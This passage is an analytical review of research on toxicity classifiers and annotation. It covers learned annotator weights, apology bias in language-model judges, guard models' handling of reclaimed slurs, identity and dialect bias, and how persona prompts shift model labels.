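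On answers, the full method had by far the highest worst-group accuracy, 15 points above plain soft labels and 11 above training on the clean set alone. On questions, it beat majority voting with GroupDRO by only 1.3 points. With 2,000 test questions and at least 15 groups, an average group has at most about 130 questions, so its accuracy has a standard error of roughly four points. The paper's small standard deviations (0.13 points for the full method) measure variation between training runs and don't include this uncertainty. The 3.5-point gain in average accuracy on questions is more credible.

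The weaker result on questions may have to do with how small the groups are. Fifteen topics and 15 labels make 225 possible combinations, so 1,000 clean questions average four or five per combination. For answers, there are 30 combinations with about 33 examples in each. Training also uses batches of 16 texts, so the "worst group" at each step may often be a single text.

A classifier trained on a thousand clean labels scored 84.95%, against 79.22% for one trained on majority votes for the entire training set. Clean labels are evidently very useful on this task, and neither majority voting nor plain soft labels uses them for training. Some of the 15-point lead must therefore come from access to them, whatever the weights contribute. Cheng and colleagues do not report the obvious comparison, which would train a classifier on plain soft labels and then retrain it, or just its last layer, on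 the clean set.

Some evidence suggests that this simple combination would do well. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes experiments in which models were tested on data from a different source than their training data. Soft labels beat majority votes on every task but one, and using expert and crowd labels together helped on the toxicity task. No single way of computing soft labels was best across tasks.

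The variant without groups adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the hardest clean examples, whichever group they belong to. On answers it reached 68.30%, so adding the groups accounts for about 60% of the improvement over plain soft labels. On questions its worst-group accuracy was a point lower than that of plain soft labels.

The best evidence that the weights capture something about annotators comes from varying the set of annotators. On answers, adding three language models to the three human annotators made most competing methods much worse, because the language models' labels were poorer, but the method with learned weights improved. On questions, the language models' labels were generally better than the people's, and the method still performed best. It seems able to give a bad source less weight without being told which one it is.

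Cheng and colleagues also report that their classifier beat every individual annotator, including GPT-4 Turbo, on answers and roughly matched GPT-4 Turbo on questions. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier because it learned from 1,000 clean labels of the same kind as those in the test set, whereas the language models had only short written instructions. The method needs a modest amount of extra compute, taking 10.4 GPU-hours for the answers, compared with 5.2 for plain soft labels and 19.3 for one model per annotator.

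### HateXplain, where the majority is the truth

An appendix repeats the comparison on HateXplain, a dataset of social-media posts with three human labels each. The table includes Snorkel, a program that estimates each annotator's accuracy from patterns of agreement and then combines the labels.

| Training method | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71.36% | 65.00% |
| Plain soft labels | 74.31% | 68.81% |
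| Snorkel | 75.08% | 69.79% |
| One model per annotator, then a vote | 77.24% | 69.75% |
| Learned weights with groups | 79.19% | 72.53% |

The learned weights again performed better, by about two points in average accuracy and three in worst-group accuracy. But HateXplain's reference labels are the majority votes of its annotators, so an outvoted annotator is always counted as wrong. A high score on this test therefore cannot show that a method recognises when the minority is right.

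It is also unclear why the method beats majority voting by eight points here. If the training votes came only from the three people, majority voting would supply perfect training labels, and no reweighting could improve on them. The gain would then have to come from something else, such as the softer targets or the emphasis on the worst group.

The same six annotators labelled all the Sec3 data, so each output of the weight network can represent one of them. Another difficulty is that three annotators from a much larger pool labelled each HateXplain post. If the outputs represent the first, second and third votes on a post, each output mixes the habits of many people, and the network can learn little about any one of them.

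### Did the warning phrase lose its influence?

As on CivilComments-WILDS, the higher worst-group score is weak evidence that the classifier stopped using a shortcut, in this case the phrases "I must remind you that" or "I'm sorry". Cheng and colleagues' one piece of direct evidence comes from the answer about the Dark Web. They removed parts of it one at a time and measured how the prediction changed. Removing the sentence about Tor changed the prediction most, while removing "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" changed it little.

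This is one answer out of 28,194, and it contains another possible shortcut, a tag that labels the text after it as the product of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training). Such a tag probably predicts toxic answers very well. If it does so equally well in the training data, the clean set and the test set, the procedure does not discourage the classifier from using it.

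The reported worst-group figures don't isolate the effect of the phrases either. On HateXplain, two of the competing methods scored 61.63% and 38.37%. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one classifier called every post toxic and the other called every post harmless. Their worst-group accuracies were 50.29% and 28.57%. A classifier that gives every post the same label would score zero on some group if the test groups were split by label, so the groups probably mix toxic and harmless texts on the same topic. Toxic answers that contain an apology would test the shortcut. One of the 15 answer topics comes close, with top words that include "sorry", "ai", "language" and "model", but the paper gives no separate result for it.

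Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, describe a test that would answer the question. They put a fixed apology in front of a chatbot's answer, left the rest unchanged, and asked language models which version was safer. A reliable judge would call every pair a tie. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the original won from the share in which the apologetic version won:

| Model | Net preference for the apologetic version |
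|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 points |
| GPT-4o | 83 points |
| Command R Plus | −2 points |
| Command R | −49 points |

Nine of the 11 models tested preferred the apology. An apology had a smaller effect when the judges compared answers from two different chatbots, moving GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts by 15 points.

GPT-4 Turbo was also one of the six annotators in the Sec3 data, which makes it more plausible that those labels contain the artefact. The size and even the direction of the bias depend on the model, so it is partly annotator-specific. Weighting can help when apologies improve one annotator's ratings but not another's. It helps much less with a bias that most annotators share. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined several models into a jury, even the best combination remained sensitive to such cues.

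### What a large weight means

For the answer about the Dark Web, the network gave three annotators weights of 0.24, 0.28 and 0.35, and the other three 0.03, 0.04 and 0.07. The large weights presumably belong to the people, since the classifier labelled the answer toxic. A network that had only learned to give people more weight on all answers would produce the same pattern, so these weights don't show that the network gave the models less weight because polite warnings skew their ratings.

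The weights are hard to interpret even in principle. In the chain-rule formula, the term for annotator $j$ depends on the label chosen, not on who chose it. In the six-vote example, Person 1 and Model 3 both voted "toxic", so the clean set gives no reason to trust one more than the other on that text. Their weights of 0.30 and 0.10 could be swapped without changing the soft label. Any real difference between them must come from other texts where they disagreed.

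An annotator's weight can rise because she is right, or because her label happens to counteract the classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. Cheng and colleagues explain that a classifier can rely on such a feature even if all the training labels are correct, so they shift the labels of some examples until it no longer does.

Suppose several people have labelled each comment that mentions "gay". If harmless mentions are the worst-performing group in the clean set, the procedure will reduce the weight of the annotator who marks every mention as toxic, as intended. But if a careless annotator has marked a real insult containing "gay" as harmless, that wrong label can gain weight too, because training on it also lowers the scores of comments with the word. This effect eases only when toxic comments with "gay" become the worst-performing group.

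This may be acceptable to someone who only wants an accurate classifier, but it is a serious drawback for separating annotators' artefacts from the core signal, because the two corrections end up in the same number. An experiment could test how well the weights track an artefact by giving one annotator an artificial habit, such as marking every mention of "gay" as toxic, and checking whether her weight falls on those comments and stays the same elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues did not run this experiment.

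### When all annotators agree

If every annotator gives text $i$ the same label $c$, the soft label is

$$\bar{y}_{ic} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} v_{ij} = 1,$$

whatever the weights are. The weight network has no influence on that label. Suppose all six annotators mark a harmless tweet in African American English as toxic because they don't know the dialect. The tweet's label stays 100% toxic, even if the clean set contains a dozen similar tweets with the correct label. Cheng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the correct label is always among the votes.

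The assumption is weakest for the errors that matter most. Other annotators usually contradict the scattered mistakes that carelessness produces, but they all make the same mistake when they share a prejudice or a gap in knowledge. Because the method relies on annotators contradicting each other's mistakes, it also needs several labels for each text. In the original example of 10,000 comments, only one person labelled each comment with "gay", so the method would leave the 40 wrong labels unchanged.

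The annotators seem to have agreed unanimously on many of the chatbot answers. One competing method, trained only on texts with full agreement, took 3.64 GPU-hours, compared with 4.83 for training on majority votes for all the texts. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, about three quarters of the answers had unanimous labels. The same calculation gives about a tenth for the questions, which have 15 categories.

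The weights can still affect how the classifier treats such texts, but only indirectly. Moving the labels of disputed tweets in the dialect towards "harmless" could offset some of the unanimous errors. Whether this works depends on how many disputed tweets there are, and it may mislabel some of them.

Part of the problem is that the annotators' weights must sum to 1, so training has to rely on at least one of them even when none is reliable. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026), a method for noisy labels in general, drops this requirement. It also uses a small clean set, but it estimates trust in the given label and trust in the model's own prediction separately. Both can be high, or both can fall to about zero when neither is reliable. This would at least allow training to ignore the misread tweets. The model's own prediction would be a poor substitute for their labels, since the model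 was trained on the same annotators' labels.

Another option is to ask for a new label. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes a system for labelling discussions among programmers. A language model labels each conversation, a second model trained on human labels estimates whether that label is wrong, and people decide every case the second model flags. Unlike reweighting, this can overturn a label that every available annotator supports. But it finds only the errors that the human labels reveal, so it would probably miss mistakes that people and language models share.

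### Clean labels and the choice of truth

Whoever writes the clean labels decides which features count as core. If those labels treat "ass" as abusive in every dialect, the procedure will give less weight on the disputed tweets to annotators who know that some dialects use the word harmlessly, because training on their labels raises the loss on the clean set. The procedure works the same way whether the clean set is prejudiced or well informed.

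Even the opening example depends on such a decision. Tor is legal in many countries, and a warning about crime is arguably relevant to whether an answer does harm. This dataset's labelling rules count telling someone how to reach the Dark Web as toxic, so the warning is spurious. Under a different policy, the warning could be a reason to call the answer safe, and the language models' votes would then be correct.

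In a follow-up study, *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2025) relabelled the validation and test examples from the Sec3 questions and answers and from HateXplain, and got a different ranking of methods. One of them had also worked on the original method. Ten experts marked every category that applied to a text, and a majority vote decided whether each category applied. The 15,063 texts received 24,034 labels, about 1.6 each. For instance, the request "I hate my neighbor and want to harm him without getting caught" belongs under hateful or violent content, physical harm and deception.

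Mean average precision measures how consistently a classifier ranks the right categories above the wrong ones. On the relabelled questions, the method of Cheng and colleagues scored 0.445, and a new method from Kou and colleagues scored 0.503. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Kou and colleagues designed their method for several labels per text, while the older method learns to choose a single label.

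The new labels raise a problem for learned weights on the 15-category task. If one annotator files a question under illegal activity and another files it under child exploitation, both may be right. Soft labels divide 100% between the categories, so giving one annotator more weight reduces the share of the other's answer, which may also be correct.

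## Language models as moderators and as annotators

Large language models now moderate comments and label training data for other classifiers. Some moderators are general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, that a site prompts with its own rules. Others are guard models, trained to screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. Because Perspective API is closing, more sites are likely to switch to one of these two types.

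Giving a language model a written policy should help reduce its reliance on spurious correlations. A model that can apply the rule "no insults based on religion" does not need to guess from the word "Muslim". But these models also learned from text in which the word and abuse often appeared together, so experiments are needed to test whether they follow the policy or the association.

### How members of a community judge its slurs

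Reclaimed slurs are a hard test because the same word can express solidarity or contempt. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which a toxicity-scoring service rated a significant number of drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked people affected by such mistakes to judge posts containing reclaimed slurs. They took 100 posts for each of three words: the n-word, which some Black people have reclaimed, the f-word, which some LGBTQ people have reclaimed, and the b-word, which some women have reclaimed. Six members of the relevant community judged the n-word posts, six others judged the f-word posts and nine judged the b-word posts.

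Agreement among the members was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.19 and 0.33 on whether a post used the slur in a derogatory way, and between 0.05 and 0.18 on what kind of reclamation it showed, if any. One annotator took a post about people wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another found it meaningless.

Members also said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the community and then if the author did not. Perspective API was the only system that Chance and colleagues compared with these answers. The last two columns show how far its "identity attack" score was, on average, from the share of members who would report the post.

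| Slur | Would report, insider wrote it | Would report, outsider wrote it | Perspective's distance, insider | Perspective's distance, outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 29% | 56% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 41% | 56% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| n-word | 24% | 54% | 0.42 | 0.14 |

A system that sees only the text has to give one score for both authors. For the n-word, the average answers are 30 points apart, so any such system will be badly wrong about one of them. Perspective gave none of the n-word posts a score below 0.40, which suits outsiders much better than insiders. (Chance and colleagues oppose guessing authors' identities to fix this, because it would support surveillance.)

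The distance of 0.14 probably doesn't indicate a good match. On n-word posts by outsiders, members' agreement was slightly below chance (−0.06), so their answers give almost no information about which posts are worse than others. A service that scored every one of these posts 0.54 would be off by about 0.17 on average, only because six people are a small sample.

The annotators came from organisations such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and Chance and colleagues do not claim that these annotators represent their communities. The study still weakens the advice to let members of the targeted group decide, since a handful of members can disagree with one another as much as anyone else.

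### Eight language models on the same posts

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) then gave the 300 posts to four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama). Most of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The reference label was the members' majority view of whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory. For guard models that return only a verdict such as "unsafe", Chance and Chang counted a flag as "derogatory".

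The models' agreement with the members (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Labelling every post as reclaimed would have been correct 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, both with extra definitions in the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, a false positive rate of 100%. Llama Guard 3 mostly assigned reclaimed and derogatory posts to the same category, hate. Training a model specifically for moderation made no consistent difference.

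All of the systems had their lowest accuracy and agreement on the n-word, and Chance and Chang see this as a burden that falls mainly on Black users. The kappa values are weak evidence for that because the members themselves agreed so little. When the choice is only between reclaimed and not reclaimed, their alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. If members agree no better than chance, their majority vote on each post is close to random, and even an excellent system could not match it.

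The members had also answered assuming that an insider wrote the post, while a guard model receives only the text. The same members might want a post containing the n-word flagged if an outsider had written it. Neither objection justifies WildGuard's results, since it flagged everything, although its developers built it for chatbot requests rather than standalone posts.

Changing the written policy helped some models. Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation, and its F1 for finding reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang describe this as a uniform shift that doesn't improve discrimination, but the drop was twice as large for reclaimed posts, which suggests both a general shift and slightly better discrimination.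 Definitions also helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3.1 and WildLlama worse.

Adding definitions to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The explanations picked up words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion". "Reclamatory" became the most distinctive term in explanations for labelling a post containing the n-word as derogatory. An explanation that repeats the policy's wording is therefore poor evidence that the model applied the policy.

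### Identity mentions and dialect

Harmless mentions of a group still cause errors. According to *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias* (Parent, Georgiades and colleagues, 2025), Jin and colleagues (2025) found that hate-speech detectors give higher hate scores to texts that mention particular identities. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), two general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged a sentence describing coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing, while Gemma-2-9B did not. Yet without added definitions, Gemma 2 was among the weakest models on reclaimed slurs.

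In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) measured how often guard models flag sentences that mention a gender or a region of origin, using a large collection of sentences from the web. To compare groups, they used only sentences that at least one of four older filters for training data had flagged. One of these filters was trained on Jigsaw's comments. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each guard model flagged. The last row shows one of the older filters, which flags any sentence containing a word from a list of sexual words.

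| System | Transgender | Cisgender | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 19.4 |
| MD-Judge | 48.1 | 33.0 | 43.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3 | 43.6 | 56.5 | 42.1 |
| List of sexual words | 76.8 | 48.5 | 61.4 | 47.3 |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that the guards over-flag transgender people and women, but the word list, which ignores context, shows nearly the same disparity. The list flagged transgender mentions 1.6 times as often as cisgender ones, and the guards did so 1.5 to 1.8 times as often. Much of the gap may therefore come from the sexual content of the pages rather than the identity terms. Sexual content may also explain the most extreme figure. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences about Central Americans, and 99.3% of those sentences contained a listed sexual word. Llama Guard 3 is the only guard whose gaps exceed the list's for both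 transgender people and women, so it is the most likely to react to the identity itself.

Many of the flagged sentences may deserve a flag, so these are not false positive rates either. Two linguistics students judged which of 500 sentences to remove from a language model's training data, and they would have kept 91.3% of those that the guards flagged. However, that is a different question from whether a sentence is toxic, and the researchers had deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Replacing "transgender" with "cisgender" in sentences known to be harmless would hold the sexual content constant. Hartmann and colleagues made such swaps for commercial services in 2024.

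The evidence on dialect has the same gap between loose and controlled comparisons. *How AI Fails* reports that toxic-bert, an older classifier, scored text in African American English (AAE) as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in standard American English, but the texts may have differed in more than dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for chatbots on pairs of texts that differ mainly in dialect, some translated by machine and some written by people. The models agreed with human preferences 4% less often on average for the AAE versions, and frequently preferred the version in white mainstream English. This is a bias in how developers train chatbots, and it doesn't give a false positive rate for any guard model.

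### When every example has the same sentence structure

Some problems lie in sentence structure, and swapping words would not reveal them. Parent and colleagues studied a dataset built by searching Twitter for posts in which a group's name is followed by a negative verb, as in "Gay people are contaminating our planet". They trained three simple classifiers on it and tested them on tweets collected without this pattern. The table shows F1 scores in per cent.

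| Classifier | Tweets with the pattern | Other tweets | Other tweets, hate against the same groups | Other tweets, some added to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 74.3 | 53.2 | 58.3 | 64.5 |
| Random forest | 70.6 | 51.3 | 52.4 | 71.2 |
| Naive Bayes | 73.6 | 58.6 | 65.3 | 71.4 |

Performance dropped by 15 to 21 points. New target groups explain only part of the drop, because the drop was still large for hate against the four groups in the training data (gay people, Jews, Muslims and women). Parent and colleagues conclude that the search pattern biased the dataset.

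That is plausible, but the two datasets also differed in their annotators and definitions, and adding some of the new tweets to the training data would help with any of these differences. Rewriting the same hateful statements with a different structure would isolate the pattern's effect.

The pattern also isn't a spurious feature in the usual sense, because the harmless 43% of the dataset came from the same search, so the pattern cannot predict the label within the dataset. The classifiers were not trained on hateful sentences without the pattern. A balanced dataset can therefore still be too narrow, and none of the tests for suspicious words would detect this.

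Parent and colleagues did not test large language models because the tweets might already have been in the models' training data. Language models have seen far more kinds of sentences and may cope better, but fine-tuning one on data from a single search pattern could bring back some of the narrowness.

### Changing who the model is supposed to be

Another problem with using a language model as an annotator is that the prompt can change the labels. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models, none newer than early 2025, on 5,000 comments in Bangla. The models had to label each comment as one of five kinds of harmful content or as "not hateful". The researchers told each model that it was an annotator with a certain identity, such as "female", then repeated the task with the opposite identity and counted the labels that changed.

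| Model | Identities compared | Labels changed | F1, first identity | F1, opposite identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Journalist / not journalist | 31.45% | 0.282 | 0.270 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Female / not female | 21.35% | 0.413 | 0.424 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | Politician / not politician | 9.03% | 0.442 | 0.430 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (70B) | Female / not female | 2.15% | 0.435 | 0.439 |
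| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Female / not female | 0.64% | 0.342 | 0.368 |

The first and last rows are the extremes of the whole study. The average quality of the labels mostly did not change. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed almost a third of its answers, but its F1 moved by only about 0.01, and the similarity of its written reasons to the human ones stayed at 0.941 (the maximum is 1). Right answers that turn wrong can offset wrong ones that turn right, and a change from one wrong label to another does not affect accuracy. Anyone who checked only the averages would therefore conclude that the identity made no difference.

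Some of the changed labels may be due to chance, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently twice, but Hasan and colleagues treat every change as evidence of bias. The smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash changed between 11% and 14% of its labels for all 11 pairs of identities, as one would expect if most of the changes had nothing to do with identity. Gemini 1.5 Pro changed 21% for gender but only 4% to 7% for every other pair, and chance alone is unlikely to explain that difference. Running the identical prompt twice would distinguish bias from chance.

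Such a shift may also not be an error. People with different backgrounds label differently, and a model prompted to answer as a woman may be imitating a real difference. But a dataset builder who writes one identity into the prompt, or none, applies that choice to every label. Many of the changes may also be from one kind of harmful content to another, which would not matter to a classifier that only separates toxic from harmless content.

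The rest of the prompt can affect a model's score more than the identity it is told to adopt. In a separate test on gender, Qwen 2.5 (7B), prompted to act as a female annotator, reached an F1 of 0.32 with the simplest prompt and 0.61 with a slightly longer one. With the longer prompt, switching to the opposite gender changed the score by only 0.002.

### One annotator for the whole dataset

In the example of 10,000 comments, other people's labels contradicted the annotator who marked every mention of "gay" as toxic. If a language model with the same habit labels everything and makes no other mistakes, it marks all 200 comments containing the word as toxic, although 130 of them are harmless. The word's toxicity rate in the data rises from 55% to 100%.

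| Group | Comments in truth | Comments according to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, with "gay" | 70 | 200 |
| Non-toxic, with "gay" | 130 | 0 |

The training data now has no comments that contain "gay" and are labelled non-toxic, which is the group that would expose the problem. The false positive rate for comments with "gay" is therefore undefined (zero out of zero), and worst-group training cannot protect the missing group. If the same model also labels the test data, a classifier that flags every comment containing "gay" gets a perfect score on those comments.

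Methods for modelling annotators also don't work when a single model supplies all the labels. A severity score needs several people to compare, a split by annotator needs at least two, and learned weights cannot alter a unanimous label. Asking the same model several times doesn't help. When Chance and Chang queried each model three times per post, the explanations were nearly identical, and for Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama they were essentially the same text. Counting such responses as separate votes makes one opinion look like full agreement among three annotators.

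Changing the annotator identity in the prompt reveals labels that vary with identity, but it can't reveal a bias that the model shows under every identity. For example, a model that marks "gay" as toxic under every identity would have no changed labels. In the Bangla study, Llama 3.2 (3B) changed the fewest labels of any model when the identity switched between "female" and "not female", but its agreement with the human labels when prompted as a female annotator was barely better than chance (kappa = 0.04).

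Using several different models is better than using one, because comparing their labels can reveal biases specific to each model. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well with each other (kappa 0.60), but Llama Guard 3 agreed much less with either (0.34 and 0.30). As with human annotators, comparison doesn't reveal a bias that all the models share. This is a problem for dialect, since nearly all the models in an earlier test shared the bias against AAE. Mixing human and model annotators helps only where the people don't make the same mistakes as the models.

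Human checks need to target the comments most likely to be mislabelled. In the example, 98.7% of the model's labels are correct, and a random check of 500 comments would include only about ten with the word "gay". Six or seven of those ten would be mislabelled, which a reviewer could easily miss among 500 comments but would notice when looking at the ten separately.

Unlike crowdworkers who have moved on to other work, a language model can relabel a comment whenever a researcher edits it. The researcher can replace "gay" with "tall" and immediately see whether the label changes. This can reveal that the model relies on a particular word even when annotators don't disagree, provided that the researcher thinks to test that word.

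### Do classifiers inherit the shift?

The experiments show that models' labels can shift with details that should not matter. A classifier trained on those labels may inherit the shift, but this is an inference, because Hasan and colleagues measured only the labels and did not train a classifier.

The inference is well supported for consistent annotator habits. Classifiers trained on human labels reproduced the link between AAE and offensiveness, and training works the same way whether a person or a program supplied the labels. Cheng and colleagues came closer to a direct test when they found that language models' poorer labels made most classifiers of chatbot answers much worse, but they did not trace any particular habit from the annotator to the classifier.

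The inference is weak when label shifts are unrelated to the text. Suppose a new prompt flips 10% of the original labels in the example at random. The toxicity rate among comments with "gay" goes from 55% to about 54%, and the flips mostly add noise. But if only 40 labels change, all on harmless comments with "gay", the rate rises from 55% to 75%. Those 40 labels are 0.4% of the data, less than the smallest share of changed labels in the Bangla study. The share of changed labels is therefore not enough on its own to predict much about what a classifier will learn.

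A direct test would use one model to label the same comments under two prompts, train a classifier on each set of labels, and compare the classifiers on test comments labelled by people. It would also need a third classifier, trained on labels from a repeat of the first prompt, to measure how much classifiers differ when their training labels differ only by chance. Results should be reported separately for comments that contain particular words or are written in particular dialects.
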